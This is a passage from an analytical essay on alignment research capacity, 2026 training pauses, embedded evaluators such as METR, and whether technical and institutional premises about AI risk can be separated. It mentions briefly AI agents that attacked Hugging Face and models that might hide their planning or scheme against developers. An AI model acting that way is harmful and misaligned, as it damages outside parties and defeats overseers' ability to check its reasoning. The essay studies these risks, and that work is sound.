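Most of these people work outside the companies that build the strongest models. According to McAleese's figures, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta employed 90 of the 620 technical staff at active organisations, about one in seven. Government bodies in Britain, the European Union and the United States employed about 135 people across the technical and non-technical lists.

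Funding figures are less reliable. Longterm Wiki, an unverified online reference, puts philanthropic funding for AI safety at $110–130 million in 2024. That would be only $100,000 to $118,000 for each of McAleese's 1,100 people, but it excludes spending by companies and governments. The leading companies are not short of money. *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (UA.News, 2026) reports that Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it went public in November 2026, more than 600 times the philanthropic figure. It is unclear how much of that will go to alignment.

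In 2023 Leopold Aschenbrenner, who soon afterwards joined OpenAI, argued that alignment was solvable but that hardly anybody was working on it. He compared 300 alignment researchers with at least 100,000 people in machine learning, and said that about seven of OpenAI's 400 staff were on its team for aligning superhuman systems. He thought the lack of a solution was almost no evidence that alignment was hard, because the same effort wouldn't have built GPT-4 either. That seems right, but so little effort also couldn't have shown that alignment was easy. One reader replied that nobody had given a coherent argument that alignment was solvable, and that believing it was solvable would encourage companies to go faster.

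Aschenbrenner wanted alignment research to change as well as grow. He thought many researchers were doing theory with little connection to real models, and that many of the others were working on techniques that would predictably fail on superhuman systems. He was also optimistic that society would respond to AI much as it had to COVID-19, and compared the situation to February 2020, a few weeks before governments acted. By McAleese's figures, the field grew from 400 people in 2022 to 1,100 in 2025, a much smaller response than the one to COVID-19.

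Companies can quickly change how many people work on safety when they want to. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work over a few months, mainly from the teams that train and run its models, and was moving more than 100 others. Together, that is more people than McAleese counted at all four companies a year earlier. Many of them will work on security, monitoring or compliance, so they don't double the number of alignment researchers. But they already know how to train a frontier model and have access to one at work.

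### What outsiders can do with a frontier model

Most researchers can only send questions to a frontier model and read the answers. The table shows what they could do with each further kind of access.

| Access | What a researcher can do with it | Who usually has it |
|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers | Test behaviour and search for jailbreaks | Any customer, once the company releases the model |
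| Raw reasoning | Check whether a model planned something that its answer hides | The developer's staff, and sometimes invited evaluators |
| Weights (the numbers a model learns in training) | Read its internal activity, retrain it, or make it misaligned on purpose to test a remedy | Anyone for open models, and the developer's staff for closed ones |
| Training data and unfinished versions | Find the stage of training that caused a fault and try again from there | The developer's staff |
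| Large amounts of computing power | Repeat a training run with one thing changed | The developer's staff, within a budget |

If the only methods that work need the weights of the strongest models, adding researchers who can only prompt those models leaves *S* unchanged. Those researchers could develop their methods on open models instead, as Chen and colleagues' agents did. But a method that works on a small model may make no difference to a production model, as in Anthropic's April experiment, and outsiders couldn't have tested the method on the production model themselves. They also couldn't have repeated the test in which Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Opus 4.8, since Anthropic never released that version.

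Even a generous customer account gives access only to models older than the ones the developer uses internally. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI, learned that Anthropic had finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026. In informal polls, employees who used the most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. People are often bad at judging their own productivity, and outsiders couldn't try the model themselves.

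For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR got access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, including the models' raw reasoning. This let it look for signs of misalignment in systems the public hadn't seen.

Wider access to a model's weights increases the risk of theft, and a thief could remove the model's safeguards. Anthropic said protecting the weights was one of its main reasons for delaying its next model, and it now requires staff to train and run its most sensitive models on computing clusters with strictly limited access. These measures will also make it harder to let outside researchers study the weights. A secure site where approved outsiders could work would ease this conflict between security and access.

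### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). The evaluators would check whether Anthropic followed its own safety practices, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of both its training process and its finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom bank regulators sometimes place inside banks. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company would do the same.

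Anthropic began giving the AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models on 15 October. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and internal tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. METR can publish without approval, though Anthropic may remove some information, such as customer data and some details of model architecture. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, METR may describe the kind of information removed and say whether it agrees with the removal.

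METR is the only evaluator with this much access. Anthropic has two lower tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest, such as the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need the company's permission to publish them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company can't make everything public because some information would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive.

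In an earlier project, separate from the six embedded staff, METR spent about 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its employees. It estimated that the company's benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and that most of the acceleration was due to AI. METR also compared the public version of Anthropic's August risk report with a private one and concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Anyone who relied on the public report would have overestimated the time left for alignment.

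The evaluators disclose in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would give other developers a "roadmap" for going faster. That risk is real, and it is also a convenient reason for a company with trade secrets to withhold evidence.

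Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, called companies' commitment to give evaluators full employee-like access excellent, but wrote in December that it hadn't entirely held up in practice. He thinks companies are letting evaluators in with less access than promised because they want to protect their intellectual property.

Six evaluators add almost nothing to the amount of alignment research, and their access doesn't give other researchers the weights, data or computing power to develop new methods. The evaluators matter much more for coordination, because a company that agrees to slow down wants to know that its rivals have slowed down too. Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step for verifying such agreements.

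### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both delayed training in 2026, for different reasons.

| What stopped | How long | Why | What the company did meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some of OpenAI's most advanced training | Two weeks in August | Its agents had attacked Hugging Face | Worked on isolation, monitoring and alignment training |
| OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | The same attack | The same work |
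| Pretraining of Anthropic's next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | Anthropic wanted better security and alignment first | Moved staff, restricted access to models, and reviewed its training data |

Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of training, in which a model learns its basic abilities from a vast amount of data. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that no security incident caused the training delay and that Amodei would extend it if necessary. Smaller research projects continue during the delay.

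Outsiders can't easily confirm any of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a hostile commentary, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date. But the company had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in its October stock-market filing, where a false statement carries legal risk, so the writer believes there was some delay. Embedded evaluators could settle the question if Anthropic let them see its training schedule.

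A company can delay a model's release and still use the model to build the next one. Amodei has written that Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June, which probably used up much of a lead of several months. Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, said that research was unlikely to slow down but that companies could keep new capabilities from the public. Keeping them from the public would protect people from misuse without giving alignment researchers much more time.

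Anthropic's other new rule limits internal use. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, the company won't use that model for research on making future models more capable, though safety research can continue. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Anthropic's three unreleased models finished training roughly one or two months apart, so a wait that long would hold back each model until about the time the next one was ready. A 14-day wait would interrupt capabilities research much less, and the company could still use its previous models for that research.

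### "An extra year or two"

In his September essay, Amodei argued that the industry should slow down because AI was speeding up its own development, and because the attack on Hugging Face could have been catastrophic if the agents had been more capable. He believes that "an extra year or two" of alignment work before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. He linked the idea to *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter from July 2026. He also wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on limits to the rate of progress, and governments to seek an agreement with authoritarian states.

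Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins", and that China called the proposal a "Cold War playbook". The US administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves. It persuaded six of them to sign the White House Accord, a pledge to work with independent evaluators or auditors, and set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Neither measure gives researchers a fixed amount of extra time.

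On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) asked for legislation that would require companies to assess risks before training and internal use as well as before release, and would let the authorities stop the training of a model that lacked safeguards suited to its abilities. He still called a complete halt "infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might get ahead, AI has great benefits, and he thinks developers can build it safely. Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant country. Without an answer, it is hard to tell how much of Amodei's opposition comes from doubts about coordination and how much from confidence about alignment.

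Amodei rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, and he thinks the right choices can make the risks very small. In effect, he is claiming that the chance of success rises steeply with effort, within the range of effort he expects companies to make. Mowshowitz replies that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it.

OpenAI's leaders published their own proposal on the same day. They would limit how much smarter than people an AI may be, and raise the limit only after a company had proved it could handle the risks of the next level. UA.News notes that the leaders don't explain what governments would do or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

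Both proposals tie the length of a delay to progress in safety instead of to a date. If governments enforced such a rule, calendar time would no longer be a fixed part of *x*, because a harder problem would get more of it. The rule would work only if the tests could distinguish a solved problem from an unsolved one, and companies would have a strong incentive to favor easy tests.

### What weeks, a year or a decade could change

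In a few weeks, companies have done work they already knew how to do. OpenAI improved its monitoring, though it still had to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. UA.News reports that Anthropic has fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities and is replacing outside software with its own. More engineers can do such work faster, so it suits a short pause with many extra staff. Nobody knows yet how the delay will affect the alignment of Anthropic's next model, because the company hasn't trained it.

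Six weeks is also enough for a good deal of alignment research on known faults. It would fit 21 consecutive 48-hour runs like those Chen and colleagues gave their agents. But it is too short for a thorough outside review. METR's reviews of Anthropic's February and August risk reports each came out about three months after the report. In the original version of the first review, published in May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic hadn't adequately supported its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. The disagreement had narrowed by November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

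Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is about 15% to 70% of the two to nine months of lead in Greenblatt's Plan C, but it is much smaller relative to the acceleration METR measured. If a dangerous system was four years away at the old pace, it is 2.1 years away at 1.9 times that pace, a loss of 1.9 years. Six weeks would restore about 6% of that loss, while "an extra year or two" would restore between half and all of it. Given METR's confidence interval, the loss could be anywhere from 1.3 to 2.6 years, and benchmark scores may not track danger closely. Still, Amodei's request may do little more than restore the time lost to AI's recent acceleration.

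No frontier company has paused for a year, so we have to estimate what a pause could achieve from the pace of ordinary research. Researchers took about four months to explain and reverse the harm that training on insecure code does to a model. At that speed, a year would allow about three rounds of discovery and repair. It would also be enough time for four outside reviews like METR's. That could make a large difference if the remaining faults are of this kind, but a year is only a small part of one of Soares's 25-year chunks.

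The value of extra time also depends on which models exist when a pause begins. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because studying alignment risks in the models of that time was like learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. He exaggerates, since OpenAI reused methods, data and code from its GPT-3 work on later models. A pause in 2023 would also have let the field grow before stronger models arrived. But he is probably right that a year with today's models is more useful than a year with the 2023 models. If so, a long halt at a weak level of AI would give researchers more time but no access to the stronger models they could learn more from.

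The closest thing to evidence about what a decade or more of alignment research can achieve is MIRI's record. McAleese dates its technical research from 2000 to 2024 and puts its size at ten people. MIRI didn't find a solution in that time, which fits the view that long periods of theoretical work achieve little on their own. But it had few researchers, and for most of those years there were no capable models to study. Nobody has tried a halt of several decades with more capable researchers, or Plan A's ten years of work with strong AIs, and the 2026 pauses were too short to test either, even on a small scale.

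## Whether the technical and institutional premises can be separated

The technical and institutional premises can be separated when the technical premise only describes the success curve. For example, someone can accept that people would have a 90% chance of aligning superintelligence with ten years of lead time, without deciding how likely a ten-year halt is. The premises can't be separated when "alignment is hard" means that *S*(*x*\*) is low, because estimating the chance of success at the expected level of supply requires guessing what companies and governments will supply.

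### The same number from different beliefs

Of three invented analysts, Ana and Ben agree about the technology, and both think more lead time would help a lot. The third, Cleo, gives 50% at every lead time.

| Lead time | Chance of success, according to Ana and Ben | Chance of success, according to Cleo | Ana's forecast of the lead time | Ben's forecast of the lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 50% | 40% | 70% |
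| 1 year | 50% | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| 3 years | 70% | 50% | 20% | 8% |
| 10 years | 90% | 50% | 10% | 2% |

Ana's overall chance of success is 0.4 × 30% + 0.3 × 50% + 0.2 × 70% + 0.1 × 90% = 50%. The same sum with Ben's forecast gives about 38%. Cleo's answer is 50% whatever she expects governments to do.

Ana and Ben agree about alignment but disagree about politics, while Cleo disagrees with Ana about alignment. A journalist who asked each of them for a single number would miss this and conclude that Ben is the pessimist about alignment and that Ana and Cleo agree. The three would also give different advice, since a treaty that guaranteed ten years of lead time would raise Ana's estimate by 40 points and Ben's by 52 but leave Cleo's unchanged.

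One way to check whether a number contains an institutional forecast is to ask for it again on the assumption that the treaty has been signed. Ana's number rises from 50% to 90%, so it contained such a forecast, but her curve stays the same.

We can also read Ana's curve as her beliefs about how much lead time alignment requires. She thinks there is a 30% chance that it requires none, a 20% chance that it requires up to a year, 20% for one to three years, and 20% for three to ten. The remaining 10% covers everything longer, including the possibility that alignment is impossible. None of these beliefs is about what governments will do. Her forecast of how much lead time society will supply is separate, and people succeed if society supplies at least as much as alignment requires.

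When two people disagree about both the technical and institutional premises, we can't always say how much of their disagreement is technical. Suppose Dan shares Ben's forecast but thinks the chance of success is 2% with no lead time or one year, 3% with three years and 10% with ten. His overall estimate is about 2%, 48 points below Ana's. If Ana adopted Dan's curve first, her estimate would fall by 47 points, and adopting his forecast as well would lower it by less than one more. If she adopted his forecast first, her estimate would fall by 12 points, and his curve would then lower it by another 36. Politics therefore accounts for either about 1 point of the gap or 12, depending on the order. Because the forecast affects Ana's estimate much more than Dan's, arguments about treaties can seem urgent to her and almost irrelevant to him.

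When a single number covers both technical difficulty and institutions, it is easy to count institutions twice. Ben thinks that alignment is 62% likely to fail. That estimate already accounts for his 70% chance that nobody gets any lead time, and it includes the cases where people get some lead time and fail anyway. Someone arguing that catastrophe is likely might treat the 62% as the technical premise and multiply it by the 70%, which gives 43% and understates the risk. Someone else might overstate the risk by raising the 62% because companies are careless.

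### The case for separating them

Carlsmith, in *Paths and waystations in AI safety*, makes the distinction about as cleanly as anyone has. He calls the technical facts the "problem profile" and says that they are set by Nature. They include which kinds of training lead a model to scheme against its developers, and how much performance a developer gives up by keeping a model's reasoning readable. The "competence profile" is the range of problem profiles on which our civilisation would avoid losing control of AI, and he regards that as much more up to us. The overall chance of avoiding failure is then

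Σ *P*(problem profile) × *P*(we avoid failure, given that profile).

If what society supplies is fixed at *x*, this sum is *S*(*x*). The uncertainty in *S* is then about Nature and involves no prediction about politics.

Careful writers already separate the technical premise from the institutional one. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* estimates how much work alignment needs, then separately estimates whether the field will finish in time. If the number of researchers suddenly doubled, the second estimate would change, but there would be no reason to change the first. Hubinger does something similar in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*. A reader can accept his description of the easy case and still doubt that companies would handle it.

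Economists drew effort curves for research long before anyone drew one for alignment. Scherer's *Time-Cost Tradeoffs in Uncertain Empirical Research Projects* (1966) studies how a project's cost relates to its expected duration, assuming that researchers can think of many approaches and that each has a low chance of working. For example, if each approach takes a year, costs $1 million and has a 20% chance of success, trying one at a time takes an average of five years and $5 million. Trying two at a time takes an average of 2.8 years and $5.6 million, and trying five takes 1.5 years and $7.4 million. Someone who believes these figures has a view about how hard the project is, without needing one about which budget the sponsor will choose.

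The easiest way to keep forecasts out of a statement about difficulty is therefore to fix a reference level of effort, time and coordination and estimate the chance of success at that level, as NASA's scale does with its "normal" effort. A reference level for alignment might be 1,000 full-time researchers with access to the weights of the strongest models, and two years between the first AI that can do most AI research and the first that could take over. A researcher who gives a 40% chance of success at that level should revise it after a new result about whether training methods carry over to stronger models, but not after an election.

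One reference level isn't enough, however. Ana and Cleo both give 50% at one year, so a survey that used only that level would miss their disagreement, while adding a ten-year level would reveal it. Greenblatt's estimates for his different plans come close to covering several levels, although each plan fixes a kind of government as well as an amount of time.

### The case against

Greenblatt's plans are a good example of the main difficulty. Institutions decide how much time and money researchers get, but they also decide how well people use them. Even if two societies both have ten years of lead time, they could differ in at least four ways:

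- **Quality of the work.** One society gives good researchers access to strong models, and the other gives most of the money to whoever is already famous.
- **Number of attempts.** One builds ten systems of gradually increasing ability and checks each of them, so it has many chances to notice that a method has stopped working. The other makes one large jump.
- **Risk accepted.** One waits until it is 95% confident, while the other goes ahead at 60%, perhaps after two years, and leaves the other eight unused.
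- **The system built.** One pays for a design with readable reasoning. The other chooses a more efficient design that nobody can read.

So the chance of success "with ten years" depends on how well people use the time. Suppose it is 95% if they use it well and 55% if they use it badly. Ana's 90% is then a weighted average, which implies that she thinks there is an 87.5% chance that people will use the time well (0.875 × 95% + 0.125 × 55% = 90%). If a scandal made her think good and bad use were equally likely, her figure would fall to 75%, although she would have learned nothing about alignment. Her supposedly technical curve therefore contains an institutional forecast, as does Carlsmith's earlier 40% premise.

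Defining difficulty as one number can go wrong in a similar way. *Understanding how hard alignment is may be the most important research direction right now* measures technical difficulty with a ratio. The numerator is how many years humanity would take to build aligned human-level AI if it refused to build any until it was more than 95% confident that the AI was safe. The denominator is how many years it will take to build human-level AI in the world as it is. The post's guesses at the ratio each group would give are about 1 for sceptics in machine learning, 1.1 to 1.5 for AI companies, and at least 2 for many researchers at places like MIRI.

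Suppose the careful world would take 30 years and the real one will take ten, for a ratio of 3. If a chip shortage stretched the ten years to 20, the ratio would fall to 1.5, and the difficulty would move from MIRI's range into the companies' range. The numerator also depends on society, since the time it takes to become 95% confident depends on how many people are working and what it takes to convince them.

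The natural reply is to add whatever is missing to the description of *x*. If Ana gives one figure for ten years used well and another for ten years used badly, her figures again don't depend on her forecast of which will happen. How much keeping reasoning readable reduces performance is a technical fact, but the decision to accept that loss belongs in *x*. In principle, people can keep adding to *x* until their figures don't depend on any forecast.

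In practice, nobody has a separate estimate of alignment's difficulty for every combination of conditions. Work, calendar time, access and coordination, at three levels each, make 81 combinations. Adding quality, attempts, accepted risk and the type of system, also at three levels each, makes 6,561. Real difficulty curves will therefore always average over some details that institutions control.

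How much this matters depends on the size of the disagreement. Ana's figure for ten years could be anywhere from 55% to 95%, depending on how well she expects people to use them. If someone else says 80%, she and that person may agree entirely about the technology. But Dan says 10%, and Ana would not go that low however diligent or careless she thought governments were, so she and Dan must disagree about alignment itself. A technical claim can be almost purely technical if the speaker says what they are holding fixed and the claim is strong enough that the remaining details don't matter. Claims that the curve is flat meet these conditions most easily.

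Two facts can be linked without either being part of the other's definition. Umbrella sales depend on the weather, but a report of rainfall in millimetres doesn't have to mention umbrellas. "Enough rain to sell out the umbrella shops" is different, because how much rain that means depends on how many umbrellas the shops have. "Alignment is hard with the effort we will get" is similar, because its meaning depends on how much effort that is. "Alignment needs ten years" is like the figure in millimetres. The time needed may still be correlated with what governments and companies do, since a harder problem may frighten governments into acting or tempt companies to hide their failures. Ana would have to account for this when she combines her curve with her forecast, because the worlds that need ten years might be more likely to get them, or less. She could still state either one on its own.

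### Fusion and cancer are relative to effort too

All this might seem to apply to every hard problem. Fusion power and a cure for cancer also depend on money, talent and time, yet no one objects that calling them hard hides a political forecast.

Fusion planners did in fact take the trouble to separate the two. ERDA's *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan* (1976), from the US Energy Research and Development Administration, lists policy variables (the perceived need for fusion, the nation's intent, and funding) and technical variables (results in physics and in engineering). Since other people would decide the policy variables, the planners didn't try to predict them. They wrote five programmes and estimated when each would have a demonstration reactor running:

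| Programme | What it assumes about money | Demonstration reactor |
|---|---|---|
| I. Level of effort research | An arbitrary, steady amount | Perhaps never |
| II. Moderately expanding | Grows, but new projects wait until there are funds | Early 21st century |
| III. Aggressive | Ample, within reasonable limits | 1998 |
| IV. Accelerated | Limited, but no longer the main constraint | Early to mid-1990s |
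| V. Maximum effective effort | Managers grant every reasonable request immediately | About 1990 |

This is a success curve with dates in place of probabilities. In 1976, the answer to "How hard is fusion?" was about $15 billion in 1978 dollars, and a date that depended on the rate of spending. ERDA warned that the dates also depended on how optimistic the planners were and how much risk they would accept. A programme that required fewer demonstrated results before each new step could meet the same date with less money. Accepted risk therefore shifted the curve in fusion, as it does in alignment.

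Fourteen years later, official advisers were aiming for a demonstration plant by 2025, and nobody has one in 2026. The 1976 planners made their dates conditional on budgets, so this delay doesn't by itself show that they misjudged the physics. Checking their forecasts requires knowing which programme the United States actually paid for. Forecasts from alignment pessimists who give only an overall probability can't be checked even in this limited way.

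Most people who call a problem hard don't need a table like that, because their listeners already assume a normal level of effort. Cancer research, for example, has had large budgets, established careers and standard methods for decades. When an oncologist says that pancreatic cancer is harder to treat than testicular cancer, listeners understand that both have had that kind of attention. Changing the level of effort might alter how hard each one is, but it probably wouldn't reverse the comparison.

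Routine alignment work has something like a normal level of effort, since developers know roughly how long it takes to make a new model follow instructions. Mankins used similar examples to explain his levels of difficulty at NASA. His easiest level includes building an engine with a certain thrust when engineers already have one with half that thrust and the same propellant. Engineers can judge how hard that is because they are familiar with both the starting point and the goal. Aligning a model slightly more capable than the last one is a similar step, so calling it easy or hard has a fairly clear meaning.

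Superintelligence has no such familiar starting point, and the field has grown too quickly for anyone to treat its recent effort as normal. One person may be imagining McAleese's 600 technical staff and another the tens of billions of researcher-years in *AI 2040*, which differ by a factor of many millions. When people in a field mean such different things by a reasonable effort, a claim that alignment is "hard" needs to state the level of effort it is measured against.

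Fusion and alignment would differ in another way even if everybody agreed on a normal effort. A slow fusion programme in the United States only delays fusion, because the next generation can continue the work. Alignment has a deadline, because somebody may build a superintelligence before the work is finished, and the companies and governments that supply the effort also have a large influence on the deadline. Fifty years of alignment research ends in success if people wait for it before building a superintelligence, and in disaster if they don't. A technical estimate for alignment therefore sounds like a prediction of doom even when the person giving it has made no prediction about politics.

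### Asking researchers for two points on the curve

In May 2021, a MIRI employee put two questions to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, and 44 answered. They came mainly from MIRI, OpenAI, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI and the funder Open Philanthropy. No respondent gave DeepMind as an affiliation, though the organiser had also contacted researchers there. Both questions asked how likely it was that the overall value of the future would be "drastically less than it could have been", and each named a different cause:

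- "humanity not doing enough technical AI safety research"
- "AI systems not doing/optimizing what the people deploying them wanted/intended"

| | Too little technical research | AI not doing what deployers intended |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | About 30% | About 40% |
| Median | 20% | 30% |

A note explained what "enough" research meant. Respondents might imagine ten thousand well-coordinated top researchers, running as emulated human minds, who work on technical safety for 200 subjective years before anyone builds human-level AI. Nothing else about the world would change. This reference level is 2 million person-years, twenty times Roger's central guess for the whole problem. It also includes 200 years of serial time, enough for eight of Soares's 25-year chunks in a row.

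The question about deployers' intentions covers the risk given the effort respondents actually expected. The question about research covers the part of that risk that the enormous effort would remove. Subtracting the second from the first gives the risk that would remain even then. The mean answers imply about a 60% chance of success with the expected effort and about 90% with the emulated researchers. If so, most of the risk respondents saw in 2021 was effort-relative.

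Four people who left comments put the risk from AI not doing what its deployers intended at 50%, but they put the risk from too little research at 10%, 15%, 20% and 50%. They are real counterparts of Ana and Cleo, with the same overall number but very different views of what research could achieve. But the gaps between their two answers had partly non-technical causes. The person who said 20% explained that work on deployment also matters and doesn't count as technical research. The person who said 10% thought a narrower reading of the other question would lower their 50% answer to about 15%.

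Other comments show how hard it was to hold institutions fixed. One respondent reasoned that a civilisation able to run the emulation project must be willing to pause everything else for it, and that this willingness would remove most of the risk. The note had ruled out any other changes to the world, but the respondent found the project hard to imagine without them. Another was much more optimistic about ten thousand researchers who spend 200 years building the AI themselves than about the same researchers handing a blueprint to a developer who might ignore it. Both cases involve the same amount of research, so the difference in their chances is entirely institutional.

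The subtraction doesn't work for some answers. At least five people rated the risk from too little research higher than the risk from AI not doing what its deployers intended, so the leftover risk would be negative. Some explained that technical research could prevent other disasters besides misalignment. Respondents may also have had different thresholds for "drastically less", because the organiser gave no figure. The sample was small and partly self-selected, so the overall averages depend a good deal on who replied. The five respondents from MIRI gave a mean of 80% for the risk from AI not doing what its deployers intended, while those from OpenAI gave about 21%.

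A February 2026 survey covered 59 people attending a summit on existential security, whom the organisers described as leaders and key thinkers in AI safety and related fields. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25% and the mean was 34%, with answers from 5% to 95%. The question covered every cause, including nuclear war and pandemics, and didn't ask how the risk would change with more research or more time, so Ana's 50% and Cleo's 50% would count as the same answer.

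The 2026 respondents were asked to choose up to three fields that most needed significantly more resources, which gives a hint about what they thought was missing. Only 15% picked technical AI safety research, which came tenth out of 14. Advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy and US-China relations ranked highest. The respondents may have thought alignment was going well, or badly for reasons that more researchers wouldn't fix. They may also have thought technical work already had plenty of money compared with advocacy. Asking them to estimate the risk with no lead time and again with ten years would have distinguished at least some of these views.
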